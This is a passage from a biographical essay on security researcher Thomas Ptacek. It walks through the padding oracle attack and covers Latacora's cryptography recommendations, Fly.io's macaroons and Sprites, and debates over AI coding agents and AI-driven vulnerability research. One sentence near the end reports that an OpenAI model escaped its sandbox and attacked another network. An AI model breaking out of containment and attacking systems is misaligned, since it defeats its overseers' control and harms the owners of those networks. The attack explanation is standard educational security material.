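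To read one 16-byte block, an attacker sends it to the server with a made-up block in front. The server runs the cipher backwards on the target block, which gives 16 intermediate bytes that the attacker can't see, and XORs them with the made-up block. The attacker tries each of the 256 possible values for the last made-up byte until the server accepts the padding, which nearly always means that the last byte of the result is 1.

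If the server accepts the value 46, the last intermediate byte must be 47, because 46 XOR 47 is 1. The attacker then XORs 47 with the last byte of the encrypted block that originally came before the target. If that byte is 78, the result is 97, the code for the letter "a".

However, the result might by chance have ended in 2, 2, which is also valid padding. To rule this out, the attacker changes the second-to-last made-up byte and queries the server again. If the server still accepts, the padding was a single 1.

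For the next byte, the attacker sets the last made-up byte to 45, so that the result ends in 2, and tries values for the byte before it until the server accepts 2, 2. The third byte requires 3, 3, 3, and the pattern continues through the block. A 16-byte block takes at most 256 queries per byte, or 4,096 in total, plus the occasional check. Vaudenay's formula gives an average of half that, 2,048. The attacker doesn't need the AES key, which could take 2 to the power of 128 attempts to guess even at its shortest length.

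Whether the attack works in practice depends on seemingly minor details of how a server handles padding errors. A TLS 1.0 server ended the session at the first padding error, giving the attacker only one guess per session. WTLS, the version for mobile phones, sent the error as an unencrypted warning and usually kept the session open. Replacing the messages with a generic error is a weak fix, because the timing can still reveal whether the padding was valid. Sohl's remedy is to authenticate the encrypted message and check the tag before decrypting anything.

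### Who uses Cryptopals, and what it leaves out

The best evidence that the exercises work comes from practitioners. Ceglowski had no background in cryptography and finished all 48 in about three weeks of fairly intensive work. He had been starting his random number generators from the current time in microseconds, which he thought was clever, until he wrote a script that guessed the starting value in seconds. In at least three exercises, he could recover a whole message from differences in the server's error messages alone. Mann, a developer with a mathematics degree, credits the exercises with much of his understanding in *The Cryptopals challenges*. Both accounts come from people who enjoyed the work, and nobody seems to have measured whether people who finish the exercises write safer software. NCC Group began publishing its own solutions seven years after the exercises went online (Sohl,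 2021, *Announcing NCC Group’s Cryptopals Guided Tour!*).

There is less evidence from teaching. *CryptoEL* (2024), a paper on a tool for schools, cites Cryptopals, but it is mainly about younger pupils, so the citation is little evidence that Cryptopals is used in class. In Brown University's *Gearup Project 1*, students attack the insecure systems of a fictional university, and one of the problems is called "Padding". Cryptopals uses the same method, but the project's method could easily have come from somewhere else.

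The exercises teach people to recognise particular mistakes, but not to show that a design has none. The first half of *Applied Cryptography* (Kobeissi, 2026), a university course, teaches students to do this with formal definitions of security and reductions, which are proofs that breaking a scheme is at least as hard as solving some well-studied problem. The second half covers the design of whole protocols. Ceglowski seems to have understood the exercises' limit. He joked that he would now replace his dumb mistakes with smarter ones, and resolved to pay an expert to check any encrypted data he handed to users.

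### Latacora

Most start-ups can't hire that expert. In an earlier version of his biography, Ptacek wrote of Latacora, "We run security teams for startups." A penetration tester's work ends when the client gets the report, but a firm that runs a client's security team stays on and has to decide what to fix first, how employees log in and which cryptography the product should use.

Ptacek lists himself, Erin Ptacek and Jeremy Rauch as Latacora's three original founders, but not Van Houtven. He gives no dates for his time there, but it fell between the decision to close Starfighter in 2016 and July 2021, when he was at Fly.io.

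### Four versions of the right answers

Colin Percival, security officer of the FreeBSD operating system and author of the backup service Tarsnap, wrote the first version of the list before Latacora existed, because people kept asking him for advice. He published it on his blog, Daemonology, as *Cryptographic Right Answers* (2009). In 2015 Ptacek, writing as tqbf, went through it entry by entry in *(Updated) Cryptographic Right Answers*. Latacora's *Cryptographic right answers* (2018) presents new answers under the company's name, beside Percival's and Ptacek's. Latacora's post-quantum edition, *Cryptographic Right Answers* (2024), credits both men for the earlier work and names no individual author. Ptacek had been at Fly.io for at least three years by then, and there is no sign that he contributed. Latacora last updated that edition in June 2026.

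In the table, HMAC is a standard way of computing an authentication tag, and NaCl is a library with most of the technical choices already made for the programmer. KMS is a key management service, in which a cloud company such as Amazon keeps the key in its own hardware.

| Task | Percival, 2009 | Ptacek, 2015 | Latacora, 2018 | Latacora, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting data | AES in CTR mode, plus HMAC | NaCl's default, then ChaCha20-Poly1305, then AES-GCM | KMS, or XSalsa20-Poly1305 | KMS, or NaCl's secretbox |
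| Storing passwords | scrypt or PBKDF2 | scrypt, then bcrypt, then PBKDF2 | scrypt, argon2, bcrypt, then PBKDF2 | argon2id, scrypt, bcrypt; PBKDF2 only for compliance |
| Public-key encryption | RSA-OAEP | NaCl | NaCl | Hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM-768, preferably from an established library |
| Signatures | RSA-PSS | NaCl, Ed25519 or RFC 6979 | NaCl or Ed25519 | Ed25519; add ML-DSA-65 for long-lived keys |

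**Encrypting data.** CTR mode turns AES into a stream of random-looking bits that the sender XORs with the message. An attacker who flips a bit in the ciphertext flips the same bit in the decrypted message, so Percival added an HMAC. He was wary of modes that combine encryption and authentication, such as GCM, because he thought they leaked more through side channels. Green's *Is there an Enigma bubble?* quotes him defending that view. Ptacek disagreed and called authenticated encryption "the only way you want to encrypt in 2015". It spares the programmer from joining the parts by hand.

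These schemes can still fail if the sender misuses the nonce, a number that must never be used twice with the same key. A reader, dfoxfranke, commented under Ptacek's list that it didn't mention this, and that with the schemes Ptacek now preferred, one repeated nonce would let an attacker forge messages. Short random nonces are too likely to repeat, and a counter can repeat values after a crash. The objection applied to Ptacek's second and third choices but not to his first, NaCl, whose default was already XSalsa20-Poly1305, which has a nonce long enough to pick at random every time. In 2018 Latacora dropped the other two and explained why.

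**Passwords.** All the recommended functions are deliberately slow, which limits how quickly someone who steals the database can guess passwords. Argon2id moved to the top in 2024 after researchers found side-channel attacks on scrypt. The order matters much less than it appears to in the table. Ptacek thought the real weakness was systems that used no password hash at all, and Latacora wrote in 2018 that a developer could choose among the recommended functions by throwing a dart.

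**Public-key encryption** lets anyone encrypt with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt. Percival recommended RSA with a specified hash function, mask function and exponent, and warned that careless decryption would leak the key. Ptacek replaced part of this recommendation with "bzzrt pop ffssssssst". He argued that RSA leaves these settings to the programmer, while in elliptic-curve systems, which NaCl uses, cryptographers have already fixed them.

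**Signatures.** RSA gave way to elliptic curves for the same reasons, and Ptacek added that nobody had paid him to look at a system that used RSA-PSS in more than ten years. But older elliptic-curve signature schemes need a fresh random number for each signature, and Sony exposed the PlayStation 3's secret signing key by reusing one. Ed25519 derives the number from the message and the key, so programmers can't repeat that mistake.

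The 2024 changes respond to the threat of quantum computers. A large enough one could break both RSA and elliptic curves, using an algorithm that Peter Shor devised in the 1990s. Nobody has such a machine, but an adversary can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, which is why Latacora treats encryption as more urgent than signatures. Its hybrids combine an elliptic-curve method with one of the new standards from NIST, the US standards agency, so an attacker has to break both. The drawback is that the new keys are larger. Latacora puts the difference at four orders of magnitude, but by its own figures an ML-KEM-768 public key is 1,184 bytes and an X25519 key is 32, a factor of 37.

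### Are short lists a good idea?

The answers age, though not as badly as one might expect. Percival told developers of client-server software to avoid SSL, the predecessor of TLS, and to ship the server's public key with their own protocol. Ptacek reversed this advice because home-made protocols tend to fail completely within 18 months. Percival also said he would not be surprised to see the SHA-256 hash function "broken" within a few years, and advised planning a move to SHA-3. SHA-256 belongs to the SHA-2 family, which was still recommended in 2024. HMAC, 256-bit keys, 256-bit random identifiers and, for backups, Percival's own Tarsnap were also still recommended. *Beyond Bcrypt* (2024) similarly describes "Use bcrypt", the advice of a famous 2010 post, as great advice at the time.

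A bigger problem is that short answers leave out conditions, and nonces are the clearest case. Readers also complained that Ptacek gave few sources, and one asked why he wanted them to avoid CBC. Another disputed his claim that Percival's own custom protocol had failed. This reader recalled that the problem was instead a repeated nonce in stored data, which TLS could not have prevented. Ptacek did spell out the conditions for Diffie-Hellman, a method for agreeing on a key, with separate advice for good libraries, bad libraries, old software, criminals and governments, but Latacora later admitted that this had "confused the hell out of everyone".

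Percival hoped that lists would teach even readers who never wrote cryptographic code to spot errors in other people's. Latacora argues that developers will probably get cryptography wrong, so they should have as few decisions to make as possible. Latacora's argument seems stronger, since a programmer with a deadline will choose something anyway, and one of Ptacek's readers was answering three or four questions a week from colleagues about such choices. The approach works best where the recommended answer is a library or service that enforces the conditions for safe use itself, and the list has moved steadily in that direction.

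### After the lattice results of November 2026

ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the new halves of Latacora's hybrids, rely on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems much faster than cryptographers had thought possible. The algorithm exploits the extra algebraic structure that makes lattices like those in the NIST standards efficient.

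The ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards are not broken. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations against their smallest versions. Older attacks need less computation, and even those are far out of reach. The new attack's speed-up appears as each structured component of the lattice grows, but the standards keep that size fixed and gain strength by adding components. The group expects the attack to improve soon but can't say whether the improvements will extend to the standards.

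It still advises organisations to continue the transition, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to speed up the transition. A day earlier, US agencies had disclosed that AI companies had also made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) recommends making no changes for now to systems that already use the new standards, since a rushed change is more likely to cause a leak than the attack is.

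Latacora's advice therefore stands, with two qualifications. First, CIRG recommends the highest security level an application can support, and Latacora chose the middle levels. Moving from ML-KEM-768 to ML-KEM-1024 adds 384 bytes to the public key and 480 to each encrypted key, which most systems can accommodate. Second, the hybrids protect against an ordinary computer that breaks the lattice half, but Anthropic's attack requires a quantum computer, and one able to run an improved version could also break X25519. Protecting against that would require a second post-quantum method based on different mathematics, such as HQC, which NIST selected for standardisation in 2025.

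## Fly.io and the essays on AI

Ptacek had moved from Latacora to the cloud hosting company Fly.io by June 2020, when the programmer Simon Willison described him as "now at Fly". He was still there in 2026. He explained a new product on the company's blog that January, and in the spring the notes to a podcast episode, cybersecpods' *The Era of AI-Led Vulnerability Research With Tom Ptacek*, listed him as "Tom Ptacek of Fly.io".

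Fly.io's customers package an application in a container, which holds a program and everything it needs to run. The company turns the container into a virtual machine and runs it on its own servers around the world, close to the application's users. Ptacek works on the low-level platform and writes long articles about it. These have covered how Fly.io keeps customers' code apart, how it decides which server runs what, and how it moves a running application and its disk to another server.

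Ptacek also served as an expert witness for Matt Chapman, who sued Chicago under Illinois's public-records law for the schema of its parking-ticket database (the names of its tables and columns). Ptacek testified that releasing the schema would not endanger the system. Two courts agreed, as he recounts in *I Went To SQL Injection Court* (2025), but the Illinois Supreme Court ruled for the city in May 2023, according to ISBA's *Chapman v. Chicago Department of Finance* (2023). A later bill would require public bodies to describe their databases to people who request data.

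### Macaroons

An API token is a string that a program sends with each request to show what it is allowed to do. In most schemes, anyone who steals a user's token can do anything the user can. Fly.io's tokens were much too powerful, and Ptacek got the company to replace them with macaroons. Google had published the design in 2014, but hardly anyone had adopted it. In *Macaroons Escalated Quickly* (2024), he admits he wanted macaroons because they were a "hipster token format".

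A macaroon is a list of restrictions, called caveats, followed by an authentication tag computed with HMAC. To issue one, the server computes a first tag, t0 = HMAC(K, n), where K is a secret key it keeps for the user and n is a value that identifies the token. To limit the token to files under /images, the holder writes that restriction as caveat c1, computes t1 = HMAC(t0, c1) with the old tag as the key, and replaces t0 with t1. A second caveat, such as "read only", gives t2 = HMAC(t1, c2).

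The holder doesn't need K or any contact with the server to add a caveat. Someone who receives the token can add more caveats but can't remove any, because removing one requires an earlier tag, and nobody can compute t1 from t2. The server knows K, so it can recompute the whole chain and compare the last tag. It then checks each caveat, and all of them must hold, so an extra caveat can only make a token weaker. A token with no caveats would allow everything, so the server has to refuse it.

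A caveat can also require approval from another service, and every Fly.io token has one that requires approval from the company's login service. The caveat contains an encrypted ticket, which the token's holder exchanges at the login service for a second macaroon. Fly.io accepts a request only if it includes both macaroons. The login service signs the second macaroon with a random key from the ticket. The caveat also contains a copy of that key that only Fly.io can decrypt, so Fly.io can check the signature without contacting the login service. The main token is of little use to a thief who can't log in, and Ptacek considers it "almost safe to email".

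Anyone who can verify a macaroon can also forge one, because HMAC uses the same key to create and verify tags. Fly.io could not trust all of its thousands of servers with the keys, so it built an isolated service to verify the tags. The other servers check the caveats and cache the service's answers. The project took over two years, and Ptacek guessed that Ben Toews, who built it with him, had mixed feelings about how complex it became.

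Ptacek conceded that "users don't really take advantage of token features", according to sysdesign-wiki's *Operationalizing Macaroons* (2025), a summary of his retrospective. The gains were mostly internal to Fly.io. For example, a server that needs a customer's secrets must present a token that traces back to something the customer did, and Fly.io can lock that token to a single machine.

### Sprites

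In January 2026 Fly.io launched Sprites, which suit coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools that let it read, run and change code by itself. People often run agents in the cloud because an agent on a laptop stops when somebody closes the lid.

A Sprite is a Linux virtual machine with a 100-gigabyte disk that keeps its contents. It takes a second or two to create, goes to sleep when idle, and costs almost nothing while asleep. In *The Design & Implementation of Sprites*, Ptacek explains how Sprites differ from Fly Machines, the company's older product. A new Fly Machine can take over a minute to create, mostly because the server has to fetch and unpack the customer's container. All Sprites start from one standard container, so each server can keep a pool of empty Sprites ready.

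Storage changed more. A Fly Machine's disk is in one physical server, and if that server fails, the customer has only the last backup. The disk also ties the machine to that server, and Fly.io took three years to work out how to move such machines properly. A Sprite keeps its data in object storage, such as Amazon's S3. The system splits the disk into chunks that never change once written, and keeps a separate map of which chunks make up the disk. The server's own drive holds only temporary copies, for speed.

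Saving or restoring a checkpoint changes only the map, not the chunks, and takes about 300 milliseconds, according to Willison. A user can therefore give an agent full control of a Sprite and undo the damage if the agent breaks something.

Most of the management software also runs inside the virtual machine, separated from the user's code by an inner container, so a faulty update affects only the new Sprites that receive it.

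Object storage is too slow for a busy production database, so Ptacek suggested building a prototype on a Sprite and moving the finished application to a Fly Machine. He was also "not so sure" about Fly.io founder Kurt Mackey's belief that the future belongs to adaptable, personal software. Mackey committed the company to this idea in *Turn And Face The Strange* (July 2026), in which he made Sprites its focus and handed over as chief executive to Scott Johnston, formerly of Docker. By then, Ben Johnson and Tim Newsham (presumably Ptacek's co-author on the 1998 paper) had rebuilt the storage system, which Mackey had built himself and called a "goblin contraption".

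### "My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts"

Ptacek made the case for coding agents in *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*, published on Fly.io's blog in June 2025. He limited the argument to software development and was inclined to believe the sceptics in art, music and writing.

Ptacek thought many programmers were judging AI coding by chatbots rather than agents. Someone who pastes a chatbot's code into an editor has to find the mistakes by hand. An agent compiles the code, runs the tests and returns any errors to the model. If the model calls a function that doesn't exist, the compiler rejects the code and the model tries again. He therefore called hallucination "more or less" a solved problem for programmers. That goes too far, because a compiler can't catch a wrong assumption about what the program should do, and tests catch only what somebody thought to test.

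He argues that models are useful because most code on most projects is tedious, and a model can write it without tiring. An agent can get a new project almost working, or spend hours tidying up tests. Much of the code will be mediocre, but he thinks that mediocre code is often fine and that models may write more thorough code than he does.

The programmer remains responsible for whatever goes into the shared version of the code. Ptacek read the output line by line and merged almost none of it without edits. His argument therefore depends on reading and correcting code being quicker than writing it, but he offers no measurements of that. He concedes that models might displace many developers, and doesn't claim to know whether programmers will be better off.

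Willison (2025) thought the essay's frustrated tone perfectly captured what it was like to argue that language models are useful. He noted that the essay drew 695 comments on Hacker News within two hours.

One of the angriest replies was *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI* by Ludicity, a blogger who runs a software consultancy. Ptacek had told readers that anyone who had tried and failed with these tools six months earlier wasn't doing what serious users now did. Ludicity pointed out that enthusiasts had sounded just as certain six months earlier. Ptacek's evidence for the largest gains came from an unnamed friend, who said that colleagues without AI seemed to be "standing still". Ptacek added that the friend had no reason to lie, but people can be sincerely wrong about their own productivity. Ludicity also quoted another programmer, Stefan Prandl, whose agent had spent five hours failing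 to fix unit tests, a chore similar to the one Ptacek recommended giving to an agent.

Prandl's example has dated, but the complaint about evidence was fair. Ludicity's objection to the passage on plagiarism was also fair. Ptacek had answered worries about copied code by saying that no profession has shown more contempt for intellectual property than programmers. If that is true, it makes some of the critics hypocrites, but it doesn't settle whether AI companies may use other people's work.

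The programmer Glyph raises a different objection in *I Think I'm Done Thinking About genAI For Now*. He was answering a genre of articles and named none of them, but his argument bears directly on Ptacek's rule about responsibility. Glyph enjoys reviewing code because the person who wrote it learns from his comments. He argues that an agent repeats its mistakes and makes them where a reviewer is least likely to look, which leaves the programmer with the worst parts of code review and none of the benefits. He also worries that if repetitive code becomes painless to write, nobody will fix the bad design that made it necessary.

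Glyph admitted that he had little experience with the tools, and Armin Ronacher, another programmer, replied that he himself had learned over time how to use them. That is a reasonable answer to the point about mistakes, but the point about design is harder to answer, since a better model makes bad design even easier to put up with.

Ptacek responded on Hacker News that his goal was not necessarily to persuade people but "to disrupt a static, unproductive equilibrium of uninformed arguments". He felt that the day's comments had vindicated him, though almost any strong reaction would have met that goal.

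His employer also had money at stake. Mackey recalls writing in 2025 that Fly.io's fastest-growing customers were all robots. According to *Fly.io Doubles Down on Computers for Agents with $25M* (2026), a Fly.io press release on the site of its investor Intel Capital, more than 8,000 of Fly.io's 37,000 customers had built their business around agents by July 2026. Such companies brought in about two-thirds of the revenue from its largest customers. Ptacek doesn't discuss this interest in the essay, although when he promoted the database SQLite in 2022 he volunteered that Fly.io was "not disinterested". The interest is a reason to want better evidence than a friend's testimony, though it doesn't make his arguments wrong.

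Ptacek's habits have since moved towards the future that Mackey described. In *Stop Making TUIs* (August 2026), he shows off several Mac programs that agents wrote for him, including a music player and a remote control for his television. He wrote none of the music player's code, and he can't explain how his thermometer program talks to its sensors. This is consistent with his earlier rule about software that other people depend on, since he has no plans to distribute these programs. He still distinguishes "vibe-coding" from "vibe-shipping", which means releasing an app that its maker has never looked at or used. He is stricter about prose. In September he advised writers to use a model as a copyeditor but never to accept any word it suggests.

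### "Vulnerability Research Is Cooked"

On 30 March 2026 Ptacek published *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* on his personal site, with a more specific prediction about his old field. He wrote that agents would drastically change the practice and economics of developing exploits "within the next few months". A substantial share of high-impact vulnerability research, perhaps most of it, would consist of pointing an agent at a program's source code and asking for zero-days, vulnerabilities that the software's maker has not yet patched. Willison credits the essay to Thomas Ptacek, while one respondent credits Thomas and Erin Ptacek.

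The essay grew partly out of an interview with Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic on Security Cryptography Whatever, the podcast that Ptacek hosts with Deirdre Connolly and David Adrian. Carlini's team had used the model Claude Opus 4.6 to find 500 validated high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. Ptacek had expected this to need specialised analysis tools, and was struck by how little tooling Carlini used. He compares this to Richard Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay on how data and computing power had repeatedly worked better than human expertise in AI research.

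Most vulnerabilities belong to documented classes, such as a program using memory it has already released. A model has learned from the published literature on these classes, and from a vast amount of source code, before anyone shows it a particular program. Ptacek recalls exploit developers who had to learn how font software arranges its memory only because that helped them attack browsers. A model already has much of that knowledge from its training.

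A researcher looks for a known kind of mistake and works out whether an attacker's input can reach it. Because an exploit either works or fails, an AI agent can check its own attempts and keep searching for as long as somebody pays to run it.

**Attention is no longer scarce.** This premise matters most, because the other two explain only why agents are good at the work. Ptacek argues that software was protected by a shortage of skilled attackers as well as by good defences. Those attackers concentrated on valuable targets such as browsers and phones, and hardly anyone examined routers, printers or hospital databases closely. If agents make expert attention abundant, attackers can target everything. Browser makers have large security teams and update their products automatically, but someone may have to travel to a regional hospital to patch its equipment.

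Ptacek spent a week asking experienced researchers about this, and reports that none disagreed about the direction. A friend at a large vendor expected layered defences to keep exploits difficult even when vulnerabilities are easy to find, and thought people who can combine agents with formal analysis tools would keep the advantage. The researcher he considers the smartest he knows agreed that agents would produce working zero-days in everything, but only as variations on published methods. Many techniques are unpublished, and agents may not be able to rediscover them. Ptacek accepts that this leaves room for people at the very top of the field. But most exploit development is not new science, and in his 15 years of paid work the findings with the most impact tended to be boring.

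The next day, PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, published a reply by its founder, Louis Nyffenegger. He argues that defenders gain more than attackers. Firms that sell exploits work in secret and can't send their targets to an outside company's model, so they have to use weaker models they can run themselves. Defenders can use the best models on their own code. A modern exploit often needs several vulnerabilities in a row, and a defender who fixes any one of them breaks the chain. Defenders also don't have to prove that weak code is exploitable before rewriting it.

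This is a good argument about a company that maintains its own software and updates it often, but a much weaker one about the hospital, which can't rewrite its printers' code. Some attackers are also less secretive than exploit vendors, and Ptacek expected that Chinese models anyone can download would have the same capabilities within nine months.

Jericho (2026), in *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition*, agreed about the direction of change but thought the real question was its speed. Jericho had asked ChatGPT "a couple years ago" to find simple flaws in a code repository, and every one it reported was imaginary, some in files that didn't exist. That test is weak evidence about the models of 2026. Jericho also believed that results like Anthropic's took considerable time and special training, but Carlini, who did the work, told Ptacek otherwise, and his account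 is the better evidence.

Jericho gave the friend at the vendor a more useful reply, which was that layered defences protect against attacks on a program's memory but do nothing when a website lets an attacker's input change its database queries. That weakens Nyffenegger's argument too, because such an attack may need only one flaw. Jericho was also concerned about the AI software itself. OpenClaw, a single AI package, had 265 vulnerabilities disclosed in 69 days.

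### Regulation

Ptacek writes that he has no strong opinions about AI regulation but is afraid of bad rules for computer security. Researchers have long agreed that disclosing a vulnerability is good because it tells the world something true and important, but he doubts that legislators agree. He imagines them writing rules while the news is full of hospitals that have gone back to paper after ransomware attacks. Such rules would burden defenders more than attackers, who could use foreign models anyway.

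A friend who works on policy thought the law would continue to protect security research. The friend pointed out that SB-1047, a California AI bill, had failed and that federal policy recognises the defensive value of AI in security. Ptacek was unpersuaded. The first prominent restriction after his essay came from a company, Anthropic, which in April withheld its new model, Claude Mythos, from general release and gave it to selected partners for security work. Willison thought the decision was necessary.

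### The forecast by December 2026

Events since March fit Ptacek's forecast about what models can do. Anthropic restricted Mythos soon after the essay, which suggests that the company also thought such a model dangerous in the wrong hands. cybersecpods introduced his spring interview by mentioning "the recent wave of AI-assisted vulnerability discovery and exploit development". Neither shows how much of this work agents have taken over.

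The more detailed evidence predates the forecast and comes from *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* itself. Ptacek puts the success rate of Carlini's method at almost 100%, and the method found a broadly exploitable flaw in Ghost, a popular system for publishing websites. Some researchers Ptacek knew were running agents over software they had already examined and finding severe vulnerabilities they had missed. This supports the premise that attention is now plentiful, but Ptacek reports it second-hand, and it doesn't show whether agents can invent the unpublished techniques his colleague had in mind.

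In July, after an OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox and attacked another network, Ptacek wrote that a freely downloadable model from 2025 could do the same in most networks if somebody built the right tools around it. This appears to conflict with his essay, in which the new models matter a great deal and special tools hardly at all. The two views are compatible if breaking into an ordinary network is much easier than finding new vulnerabilities, which is probably what he meant.

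The reports from software maintainers are harder to interpret. Open-source developers had complained for 18 months about receiving many worthless AI-written vulnerability reports, and Ptacek predicted a steady supply of real ones that projects might struggle to fix in time. By March, some of his contacts were seeing sharp rises in valid reports. Jericho replied a week later that others were seeing sharp rises in "absolute slop". Both are probably right, since careful and careless researchers use the same tools, but neither writer names a project or gives a count.

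Without such counts, nobody can say whether agents now do most high-impact vulnerability research, as Ptacek thought they might. His warning about neglected equipment is also unresolved, because it depends on how often criminals use agents against hospitals and banks, and neither he nor his critics give figures for that.
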